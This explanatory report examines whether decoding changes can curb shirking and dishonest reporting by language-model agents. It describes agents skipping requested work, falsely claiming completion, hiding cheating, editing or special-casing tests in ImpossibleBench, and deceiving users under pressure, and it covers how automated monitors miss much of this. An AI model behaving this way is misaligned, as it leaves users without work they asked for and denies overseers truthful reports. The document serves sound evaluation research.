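# Can decoding choices make language models work harder and answer more honestly?

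## How decoding works and what counts as shirking or dishonesty

A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every token (usually a word or part of a word) that could come next. Decoding is the separate procedure that uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer or reaches a length limit. Decoding does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can replace the decoding procedure with a few lines of code.

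People who give language models long tasks often complain that the model skips parts, stops early, or reports work as finished when it isn't. Decoding is an appealing place to look for a fix because it is easy to change and the decoder picks every token in the output. How much a fix can help depends on what decoding rules can alter and on why the bad output was likely in the first place.

### From logits to tokens

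For each candidate token i the model computes a raw score, the logit zᵢ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over the model's whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. For a given T, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A temperature below 1 widens these differences and concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, while a temperature above 1 narrows them and spreads probability more evenly.

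Suppose an agent (a model that works through a task with tools) has completed three of the five parts a user asked for and is about to begin its next sentence. To keep the arithmetic short, this example gives it only three candidate tokens.

| Candidate | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Done" | 2.0 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| "Next" | 1.0 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| "However" | 0.0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

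At temperature 1, "Done" is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as "Next". Halving the temperature doubles the gap between their scaled scores, which makes "Done" e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Doubling the temperature to 2 raises "Next" to 31% and lowers "Done" to 51%, but no temperature makes "Next" more likely than "Done".

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. In the example, that is "Done" on every run, so the user would never learn that the model gave carrying on a probability of about one in four. Temperature 0 is treated as greedy decoding because the temperature formula would otherwise divide by zero. Google notes in its documentation for older Gemini models that outputs still vary slightly between runs at this setting. It also recommends raising the temperature when an answer is too short or too generic. This is a decoding remedy for something close to low effort,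 but Google offers it as a troubleshooting tip, not a test result.

Two common rules remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. With k = 2 at temperature 1, "However" is removed and the other two tokens share the total 73 to 27. Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to a threshold. In Google's example, the tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, so only the first two are kept. The number of tokens kept therefore depends on how concentrated the probabilities are. With a threshold of 0.8 in the earlier example, top-p keeps "Done" and "Next" at temperature 1, but only "Done" at 0.5 (if the software applies the temperature first, which not all software does). Both rules are meant to keep out nonsense, but in that example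 they also remove "However", the one token that might have opened an admission.

A rule has to alter individual logits to change the order of the candidates. Logit bias adds a fixed amount to the logits of tokens the user names. Adding 1.5 to the logit of "Next" raises its probability to 59%, against 36% for "Done", so greedy decoding would now pick "Next". But the bias applies everywhere, including places where "Next" is the label on a button. Repetition penalties lower the logits of tokens that the text already contains. A frequency penalty subtracts more with each occurrence, and a presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount once. These penalties stop a model from looping, but a strong one damages code, where variable names have to recur.

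Ending the answer is also a token choice, because the end marker has a logit like any other token. When a model stops too early, there is a definite step at which the decoder picked that marker. A skipped part has no such step. The model writes its way past the missing work over many tokens, none of which need look odd by itself. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole answer y to an input x as a product over its tokens:

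p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor depends on the input x and on everything the model has written so far. Decoding rules act on the factors one at a time. Rewriting the instructions changes x, and therefore every factor.

### Shirking and shortcuts in practice

Effort-shirking is doing less of a task than the user asked for and less than the model can do, so a model that leaves out a proof it could never have found is not shirking. A dishonest shortcut is meeting the visible test of success without doing the task, or reporting work that never happened. It overlaps with reward hacking, which is scoring well on a measure of success in a way its designers did not intend, such as by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. A model that does this and plainly tells the user is still reward hacking, but it is not being dishonest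 about it.

The most detailed public description of both behaviours is *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It draws mainly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic models that newer ones have since overtaken. He gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper and testing some variations, and told it to work autonomously and thoroughly. It often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its output. It tended to skip the harder parts, where failure was likely and no program could easily check the result.

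One of Greenblatt's cases shows both behaviours. He asked Opus 4.5 to make a codebase asynchronous so that a user could interrupt the program at various points. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones, built none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because they covered code that had not changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it answered that it hadn't. He then explicitly told it to remove the old versions, but it did only part of this and again didn't mention what it had left undone.

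Other cases in the Redwood Research account concern cheating more than idleness. Greenblatt had several agents work in parallel on raising a score, then asked a model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach was blatant cheating. The merging model did not flag this, though it confirmed the cheating as soon as he asked. He lost time tuning a mixture built on a fake result. Agents working on software exploits sometimes simulated parts of an attack and presented the outcome as a full success. Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very hard tasks without a clean automatic grader.

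Greenblatt's account is one expert's experience, and most of it doesn't come from a fixed set of tasks or include a count of attempts. He acknowledges that he mostly uses models on work that is hard to check, often for long stretches without supervision, and he expects these behaviours to be much less common in ordinary software work under close supervision. He also reports that he has not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. For many of the cases, he cannot tell how much is misalignment and how much is lack of ability. His account is evidence that the behaviours occur and of what they look like, but it can't be used to estimate how often they occur in other people's work.

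It may also date quickly. Greenblatt put about 70% on these exact behaviours becoming much rarer within a year, and about 45% on their nearly vanishing. Eight months later, documentation still addresses them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests prompts that tell the model not to end its turn while the task is incomplete and to account for every part of the request, and OpenAI presents its prompts as a response to behaviour it has seen in these models. But OpenAI's explanation differs from Greenblatt's in that it says GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for approval when the user's intent is unclear. An agent can leave the same work unfinished whether it stops to ask permission or because it has found an excuse.

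### Truthfulness and honesty

A model is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if what it says matches what it holds to be true or what it did. To illustrate the difference, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, imagine asking a model twice which company developed the first commercial microprocessor, once plainly and once after the user has professed loyalty to the chipmaker AMD. The right answer is Intel. They class it as hallucination if the model answers AMD both times, and as deception if it answers Intel to the plain question but AMD to the loyal customer. Answers that vary without a pattern are guesses.

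What a model "holds to be true" has to be defined by something measurable, because nobody can look up a model's beliefs. Wu and colleagues use a simple question as a stand-in for belief and a harder, related question as the expression. Each puzzle lists invented people and who can contact whom, and the model must say whether one person can reach another. The behaviour score is the probability that a model gets the long puzzle wrong while correctly answering an easier sub-question of it in the same conversation. The intention score is the logarithm of the ratio between a model's accuracy on puzzles whose right answer is "yes" and its accuracy on equally hard puzzles whose right answer is "no". A value far from zero indicates a systematic bias. Wu and colleagues also reverse the wording of each question to cancel out any preference for the word "yes" or "no". Both scores rose with difficulty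 for most of the 16 models tested.

Wu and colleagues say that neither score proves deception on its own. A lean towards one answer could be a systematic hallucination, and a model with limited ability could also get the easy question right and the hard one wrong. They treat high values on both scores together as strong evidence of deception. That seems premature, because a model that can follow short chains of contacts but answers "not connected" whenever a chain gets too long would score high on both without concealing anything. The scores also rise with difficulty, which fits this explanation at least as well as deception.

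Reports about work can be checked against a log of what the agent did, which is a more reliable standard than the model's beliefs. The statement in Greenblatt's "additive approach" summary was true, since the old versions did remain, but the summary was misleading because it omitted everything else. A sentence-by-sentence check for truthfulness would pass it. Agents also make false statements about their work. At one point Greenblatt let the agent exit only after it output a sentence certifying that it had finished the task and gone through a checklist, and sometimes it output the sentence without having done so. Decoding is best at making particular words appear, but in that case the words were not evidence that the agent had done the work.

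### Why the cause matters

In another case from Redwood Research, Greenblatt asked an agent to set up some new machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported the task as done. At least four different sequences of events could lead to that same report.

The model may be unable to do the job. For example, it may not be able to repair the script or tell a fatal error from a harmless warning. In that case, no likely output contains the right work, so a rule that reweights likely outputs has no correct output to make more likely. A higher temperature would make the failures more varied.

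A model can also fail to notice a problem that it could have recognised. Greenblatt had a model build a dataset of questions that take several steps of reasoning, and in the first version each question gave away an intermediate step. When asked to show some examples, the model presented a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw, though it identified the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues. Decoding could help here if it leads the model to do a check it would otherwise have skipped, for example by keeping it working for longer. A rule that affects only the wording of the final report acts too late to prompt that check.

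The third possibility is that the model detected the failure but didn't mention it. Greenblatt thinks this is what happened with the script, because the agent acknowledged the errors when he asked. A decoding change is most promising here, because the information is already in the text and a short, ordinary sentence would convey it. But his question changed the input. An admission that is very likely after "did the script work?" might have a probability of 20% or one in a million in the middle of a cheerful summary. A modest logit bias could make the admission the usual outcome if it started at 20%, but would have no noticeable effect at one in a million.

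Finally, an answer may be short because someone asked for brevity. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise by default than earlier models and advises developers to revisit leftover instructions such as "be concise". Such an instruction can be the only reason a one-line status report omits the script's errors. The solution is to change the instruction, since a decoder that forces longer output may only add padding. A long answer is not good evidence of effort either. Anthropic tells developers moving to Claude Opus 5 that a lower effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks, does not reliably shorten the visible answer.

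Asking the model afterwards does not cleanly show whether it failed to notice a problem or noticed it and kept quiet. Greenblatt reasonably reads the ready admissions as a sign that the model may have known "at some level", but a model that found the problem only when the question prompted it to look again would give the same answer.

### Which controls a user has

With open weights, meaning a model anyone can download and run, the user has all the controls described so far. The user can also see and edit the logit of every token in the vocabulary at every step, force a particular token or block the end marker. Si and colleagues sort methods that need no training by whether they act on the input, on the model's internal state (as activation steering does) or on the output. Input methods work through any interface. They list output methods as requiring access to logits and therefore open weights,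 which is true of editing logits but not of drawing several complete answers and choosing among them. Of the 27 papers they collected, 22 aim to reduce unsafe output or to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The other targets in their survey are truthfulness and bias, and it has no category for effort.

Users get much less control through a provider's interface, and the newest models offer almost none of the traditional settings. OpenAI tells developers moving to GPT-6.2 to omit temperature, top-p and the settings that return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens). Its list does not mention logit bias, so developers who want to use it would need to test whether it has any effect. GPT-5.2 accepted temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort was "none", according to *Request for Compatibility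 Matrix*, a table that users compiled on OpenAI's developer forum. That setting was a way round the limits on sampling, but OpenAI now tells developers who relied on it to use "low".

From Claude 4.7 on, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a temperature below 1 or a top-p other than the default of 0.99 produces an error, and the interface caps temperatures above 1 at 1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k for its latest models. These models also reject prefill, where the developer writes the opening words of the answer and the model continues from there. Prefill was the closest customers could get to forcing tokens. The remaining control is an effort setting with five levels. Claude Haiku 5.5, the small model Anthropic launched in October 2026, can also reject the sampling settings,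 according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The older Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them. Greenblatt was using Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which predate Claude 4.7, so in principle somebody could test whether temperature affects what he saw.

When a setting causes an error, the developer at least knows that it did not apply. According to Anthropic's documentation, its compatibility layer, which lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude, silently ignores logit bias, both kinds of repetition penalty and requests for log-probabilities. An experiment on logit bias run through that layer would compare the model with itself under identical settings, and any difference would be noise.

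Google also silently ignores temperature in some models. Schmalbach, in *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature …*, reports from Google's migration guide that both models accept requests containing a temperature, top-p or top-k value but ignore it, and that later generations will return an error. For Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, Google (2026) points developers to a separate page of interface changes, which is the place to check before relying on any of these settings. According to an older reply in Jiri_Podivin's forum thread, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, log-probabilities were unavailable through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply does not cover Google's native interface.

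Without log-probabilities, a user can estimate how likely a behaviour is by sending the same request many times and counting how often it occurs. If an agent admits a failure in 9 of 100 runs, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so this method can detect a large change but not a small one. It is also slower than reading the logits once.

Complaints about shirking come mostly from people using closed frontier models, but the methods that edit logits run on open models. The four models on which Si and colleagues ran their own tests have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. A decoding change that helps a model of that size on short questions may do little for a frontier agent several hours into a task, and only the provider can test this on the newest closed models.

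## Measuring the behaviour before changing the decoder

Testing whether a new decoder makes a model shirk or cheat less requires counting how often the model does so under the old and new decoders, with the same tasks and instructions. "Lazy" and "dishonest" are too vague to count, so the tester needs questions that two people reading the same output and log would usually answer the same way.

### What to count

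The obvious measure of effort is the share of requested parts that the model completes. The tester should list the parts, and write a check for each, before seeing any output. For Greenblatt's codebase conversion, the list could be that the program runs on the asynchronous functions, that the user can interrupt it at the required points, and that new tests cover the interruptions. By his account, the model's first attempt would score zero out of three, even though it wrote a lot of code.

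A low score indicates shirking only if the model could have done more. A rough way to check is to ask for each part of the task on its own in a fresh conversation. If a model completes nine of ten parts separately but only six together, it probably shirked three of the four missing parts and couldn't do the other. This check overstates shirking a little, because coordinating ten parts is harder than doing each alone.

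To measure honesty, the tester compares the final report with the log. "All tests pass" is false if the log contains a failing test or no test run. Counting the runs that contain a false claim is better than measuring the share of claims that are false, because a decoder could lower that share just by adding easy true statements to the report. Missing work that the report doesn't mention, as in the "additive approach" summary, should be counted separately.

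Word count is easy to compute but is a poor measure of effort, especially for decoding changes. A rule that lowers the logit of the end marker lengthens answers by construction, so longer answers show only that the rule is active. An honest report can also be shorter than a false one, since "The migration failed" takes fewer words than an invented account of its success.

### A comparison that changed two things at once

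In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) set out to measure laziness and bad decoding. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and a DeepSeek model three types of request: explain several listed topics in quantum mechanics, list at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values, and write an essay of a stated length, such as 1,000 words. The "greedy" mode used a temperature of 0, and the "detailed" mode used about 0.7 and a system instruction to be as detailed, exhaustive and lengthy as possible. They scored each greedy answer from 0 to 1 for how many expected concepts it mentioned.

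| Model and request | Words, greedy | Words, "detailed" | Concept score, greedy | Missing from greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, quantum topics | 313 | 552 | 0.70 | 2 of 5 topics |
| GPT-4o, alignment list | 299 | 269 | 0.90 | 3 of 8 items |
| GPT-4o, essay | 326 | 988 | 0.40 | about two-thirds of the length |
| DeepSeek, quantum topics | 152 | 414 | 0.30 | some topics, number not given |
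| DeepSeek, essay | 130 | 712 | 0.20 | 87% of the length |

Every greedy answer was incomplete, which is decent evidence that these models under-delivered on these requests, but it doesn't show that greedy decoding was the reason. The added instruction asked for length, so it is the more likely cause of the longer answers. Separating the two effects would require testing each temperature with and without the instruction. Ma and Liu also report only one word count per cell, although length would vary from run to run at temperature 0.7.

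Their results also show the trouble with proxies. They give completeness figures only for the greedy answers, so we can't tell whether the longer answers covered more of the request. In the alignment list, the "detailed" answer was the shorter one. The greedy list scored 0.90 for concepts even though three of its eight items were missing, so tuning a decoder to raise that score would have done little to make it supply them.

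In a second experiment, Ma and Liu looked for cases where greedy decoding misses an answer to which the model assigns a higher probability. They report one puzzle, about two trains meeting, on the smaller GPT-4o mini. The token log-probabilities of the model's greedy answer totalled −32.84. Ma and Liu then put their own correct solution in the prompt, had the model rewrite or verify it, and recorded a total of −52.63. The model's own answer was thus roughly 400 million times as probable, and they concluded that they had found no decoding failure.

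The greedy answer was already correct, so the decoder did not miss a better one. The paper's discussion section describes that answer as wrong, which contradicts its results. The two totals are also not comparable, because they come from different prompts. Each extra token normally lowers the total, and less familiar wording lowers it too, however good the reasoning is. A more useful experiment would collect many puzzles that greedy decoding gets wrong, then score the wrong and right answers after the same prompt.

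A third experiment bears on whether models skip work because they forget part of the request. Ma and Liu placed 12 facts in a long conversation full of irrelevant text. GPT-4o still recalled all 12 when they stopped its test at turn 142, and DeepSeek did so through turn 200. Restating facts is easier than acting on them, but these results make forgetting a less plausible reason for dropping three items from a short request.

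### Tests that only a cheat can pass

When a model passes an ordinary coding task, somebody has to read the code to find out whether the solution is honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making honest success impossible. It takes existing coding tasks and changes the unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the right output, to contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, for example, a test that required f(2) to equal 4 now requires 5. In the "conflicting" version, the suite contains both tests, so no consistent function can pass. The agent is instructed to follow the description and leave the tests alone. Any pass therefore involves breaking the specification, and the hack rate is the share of tasks passed.

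Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests, and some of them didn't work. Zhong and colleagues checked the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source projects, by running the original human fix and an empty change against the new tests. They dropped any task where either one passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do this for LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, because it lacks standard solutions. They ended up with 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks in each version.

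GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests despite the instruction not to. Others recognised the test inputs and special-cased them, counted calls to return different answers to the same input, or redefined "equals" so that a value matched anything.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate was 92% under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting GPT-5 stop and flag the problem for a human lowered its rate from 54% to 9%, though the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average rate across models from 33% to 38%. Comparisons of decoders on these tasks have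 to hold the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts fixed, because a small change in any of them could affect the rate far more than the decoder does.

A pass proves cheating, but a model that tried to cheat and failed gets the same score as one that reported the contradiction. A model that edits a test and openly admits it also counts as cheating. Reading the transcripts helps tell some of these cases apart, but automated monitors miss a lot. The Claude models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case they missed, Claude Opus 4.1 justified the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility", the same excuse Opus 4.5 gave Greenblatt.

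### Separating deception from inability

Test results can't show what a model tells the user when it can't meet a request. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) measures this with 720 prompts about software work, half in Chinese and half in English. In its "active deception" tasks, the user wants something infeasible, such as proof from a few tests that a system has no defects. The model writes its reasoning in one field and its answer in another. Liu and colleagues count the response as deceptive if the model recognises the problem but still presents the goal as achievable. If the model never recognises the problem, they record a hallucination or capability failure instead. In "passive deception" tasks, the user openly asks for help misleading others, for example with a report that a failed deployment succeeded. Any substantive help counts as deceptive.

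With no reward or pressure in the prompt, each model gave 120 responses of each type:

| Model | Active deception | Capability failure on active tasks | Passive deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5% | 0.8% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 35.8% | 2.5% | 56.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 1.7% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 2.5% | 98.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.0% | 5.8% | 99.2% |
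| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 90.8% | 0.8% | 90.8% |

The active rate is a closer match to a false claim of completed work than the passive rate, which measures how readily a model helps a user deceive someone else. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, as GPT-5.5 did.

A low rate can also rise sharply under pressure. When the user mentioned consequences for failure, GPT-5.5's active rate rose from 2.5% to 55.0%. In one task, it first explained that tests cannot prove the absence of defects. Under pressure, it redefined a "zero-defect launch" as one with no open blocking defects in the current test scope, and concluded that the system qualified. A decoder tested only on neutral prompts could therefore look unnecessary for GPT-5.5, or effective for a model that would still show the behaviour under a deadline.

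Liu and colleagues judge whether a model recognised the problem mainly from its written reasoning, which is a weakness for decoding experiments. A decoder that cuts the reasoning short could remove the sentence that shows the model recognised the problem, and the same misleading answer would then count as a capability failure. Reporting the combined rate alongside the two separate rates would expose this.

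Liu and colleagues used Kimi-K2.6, one of the tested models, as the judge. It agreed with the final human labels on 94 of 100 responses, while the two other candidate judges agreed on 88 and 89. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where the interface allowed it and used the provider's defaults elsewhere, so the table compares models under somewhat different decoding settings and doesn't measure the effect of changing them.

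### Effort in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a developer's report on tests of a new model's abilities and safety. The diligence section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, includes several measures that others could copy.

In one test, Anthropic gives the model a transcript of a coding session that partly failed, with failing tests or missing features, and requests a summary without asking whether anything went wrong. Opus 4.8 left out the important failures 3.7% of the time, against 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. This test suits decoding experiments because every decoder can be given the same recorded failure, so only the reporting can differ. It can't show whether a decoder makes the model do more work, because the coding session is already over. Anthropic also notes that the model did not produce the transcripts itself.

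Another test measures lazy investigation. Anthropic writes small, misleading codebases in which, for example, a function silently caps a value, so the model has to trace several files to find out what the program does. Opus 4.7 answered wrongly 25% of the time and Opus 4.8 never did. Opus 4.8 was also the first model to get a perfect score on a test where the analysis code mishandles bad data, for example by turning broken measurements into zeros. Anthropic calls all of these relatively simple "toy" evaluations and says the failures are most likely in much longer sessions.

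A test that a model already passes every time cannot show that a decoder helped, and these tests are reaching that point. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports another perfect score on the flawed-data test and a perfect score on a new lazy-investigation test. In the new test, the agent investigates a failing computing job, and the right decision is always to leave the machines alone. Opus 4.7 did better on it than the more capable Mythos 5 because, according to Anthropic, it was more hesitant to act, not more thorough. A decoder that made a model more hesitant would therefore appear to reduce laziness on this test. Adding cases where the agent should act would prevent that.

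For longer interactions, Anthropic uses an automated audit that runs roughly 1,600 scenarios twice on each model, for about 3,200 investigations. It scores false completion claims, important omissions and failures to disclose bad or lazy behaviour separately. Separate scores seem right because measures of honesty can move in opposite directions. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), the model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it completed a task. But it more often follows a system prompt telling it to assert something it knows is false, when it judges the harm to be low.

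Hack rates vary just as much with the tasks. On a large set of coding tasks used in training, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cheated and got rewarded for it in about 0.06% of attempts, against 0.12–0.44% for earlier models. On new tasks where the model operates a computer through its graphical interface, the rate of reward hacking was around 15%. Even a perfect decoder could lower the rate on the coding tasks by only about 0.06 percentage points, and an experimenter would need an enormous number of runs to detect the change.

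### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the old decoder cheats in a share p₁ of runs and the new one in a share p₂. For independent runs, the usual approximation for the number needed in each arm is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated before rounding the two values in the sum. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at 5% significance, which has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

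Detecting a fall from 25% to 20% takes 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 runs per decoder. Detecting a fall from 25% to 5% takes only about 46, or a few more with an exact test. Running each decoder once on the 349 SWE-bench tasks in ImpossibleBench would reliably detect a fall from 25% to about 16%. With the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, the rate would have to fall to about 10%. Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones, because a model that cheats on a task once will tend to cheat on it again.

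Published comparisons may well be smaller than this. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a hack rate on impossible coding problems of 37.5% normally and 20.0% with a prompt against hacking. For Opus 4.6, the rates are 45.0% and 37.5%. All four are multiples of 2.5%, as 40 attempts per condition would produce. If there were 40 independent attempts per condition, a gap as large as Mythos Preview's would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

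Running both decoders on the same tasks and comparing them task by task can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed. The standard method is McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the outcome changed. Liu and colleagues used it for their own comparisons. If the new decoder stops the cheating on 8% of tasks and starts it on 3%, the net fall is 5 percentage points, and about 340 tasks are enough to detect it. The reduction is smaller if the new decoder changes more outcomes in both directions.

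Trying many settings can also make a useless one look effective. Someone who tests 20 useless settings independently at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. Picking the setting on one set of tasks and then measuring it on another avoids this problem.

### Why ability has to be measured too

A decoder can lower the hack rate by making the model worse at programming. Suppose that a higher temperature cuts cheating on impossible tasks from 54% to 30%, but also cuts the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 45%. Both rates fall by about 44%. The most likely explanation is that the decoder makes all of the model's code worse, including the code it uses to cheat. Zhong and colleagues report performance on the original tasks next to each hack rate, and decoding experiments need both numbers too.

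On other measures, a loss of ability looks like more cheating. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a held-out set that tested them in combination. *SpecBench* defines reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out tests. Nearly all models did very well on the visible tests, but weaker models had larger gaps, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as more hacking.

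Some of the gap certainly came from hacking. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But an agent that tried honestly and failed to make its features work together would produce the same gap. A decoder that made the model worse at programming could therefore raise its hacking score on SpecBench and lower it on ImpossibleBench without changing how willing it was to cheat.

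Refusals need counting as well, because a model that declines everything never makes a false claim. When Liu and colleagues added a reminder to be honest, active deception across four models fell from 63.1% to 17.7%. With the reminder, refusals on 100 harmless requests rose only from 6.25% to 8.5%, so blanket refusal can't account for the improvement. A decoder that makes openings such as "I can't" more likely should have to pass the same check.

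## Adjusting next-token probabilities

Researchers have proposed many decoding rules that change a model's logits at each step. Most aim to reduce false statements rather than skipped work or cheating. Several made models much more truthful in early tests, but tests on newer models have found little of that improvement, and simply changing the temperature works about as well as the more elaborate methods. Temperature also seems to be the only one of these controls tested on cheating, and the results are mixed.

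### Temperature and factual answers

Setting the temperature to 0, so that a model always picks its most probable token, seems to make little difference to accuracy. Developers often use this setting on the theory that the most probable token is the best-supported one. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports a test of four open models on 1,094 knowledge questions at temperatures 0 and 1, with the same prompt, reasoning settings and length limit. The share of questions on which a model recalled the complete answer changed by less than half a percentage point for every model. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it was 15.8% at temperature 0 and 16.0% at temperature 1. The questions were obscure, however, so the incomplete answers were probably due to a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of effort.

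*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) covers questions about supplied documents, including questions about things that don't exist. The median model invented an answer to about a quarter of those. Changing the temperature rarely changed a given model's overall accuracy by more than 3 points, whereas the best and worst models differed by more than 70. A temperature of 0 was suboptimal for roughly 40% of the combinations of model and document length.

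### Subtracting a worse prediction

Contrastive methods compute a second, deliberately worse set of logits at each step and push the model away from it. Si and colleagues give the general form as

z̃ = z − λ · z_ref

Here z is the model's own logits, z_ref is a worse set of logits, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The methods differ mainly in where the worse set comes from. Contrastive decoding takes it from a smaller, weaker model. DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) takes it from an earlier layer of the same model. ROSE gets it by running the same model a second time with a prompt designed to elicit bad behaviour.

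Plain subtraction can promote nonsense, because a token that both predictions rate as nearly impossible may still have a high ratio between them. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, therefore kept a cut-off from the earlier work on contrastive decoding. If p is the model's own prediction and r the worse one, the score of token i is

sᵢ = log pᵢ − log rᵢ if pᵢ ≥ 0.1 × the highest p, and −∞ otherwise

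The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Subtracting log-probabilities has the same effect as subtracting logits with λ = 1, because each prediction's log-probabilities differ from its logits only by a constant.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output becomes a prediction. DoLa also turns an earlier layer's output into a prediction in the same way, which gives a rougher guess. In LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, Chuang and colleagues saw that guesses for easy words settled by the middle layers, while guesses for names and dates kept changing until the end. They interpreted the late changes as the later layers adding factual knowledge. In their illustration about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is about equally likely at every layer, but the right answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the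 later ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last layer gives "Seattle" 50% and "Olympia" 40%, and an earlier layer gives them 50% and 10%. Greedy decoding picks "Seattle". Dividing each token's last-layer probability by its earlier one gives 1 for "Seattle" and 4 for "Olympia". If no other token passes the cut-off, rescaling these ratios to sum to 100% gives "Olympia" 80% and "Seattle" 20%. A token that rose from 0.001% to 0.1% would have a ratio of 100, the highest of the three, but the cut-off removes it because 0.1% is less than a tenth of the top token's 50%.

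At each step, DoLa contrasts the last layer with the candidate layer whose next-token distribution differs most from it, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. The user has to choose the group of candidate layers using validation data. Later layers worked best for short factual answers, and earlier ones for long passages and reasoning.

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task classified each answer by whether it was truthful and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. The table gives the percentages without and with DoLa.

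| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 96.3 → 98.3 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 93.6 → 94.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
| LLaMA-33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 84.5 → 94.7 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

The combined score rose by 12 to 17 points, the figure people usually quote, but the reasons differed between models. The two smaller models gave more true answers. LLaMA-33B gave fewer, and its combined score rose the most because it stopped declining to answer. When asked about the effects of red shoes, it had no comment under greedy decoding, but with DoLa it replied that the shoes make it harder to hide. A user worried about effort may well want fewer non-answers, but this doesn't mean the model is more truthful.

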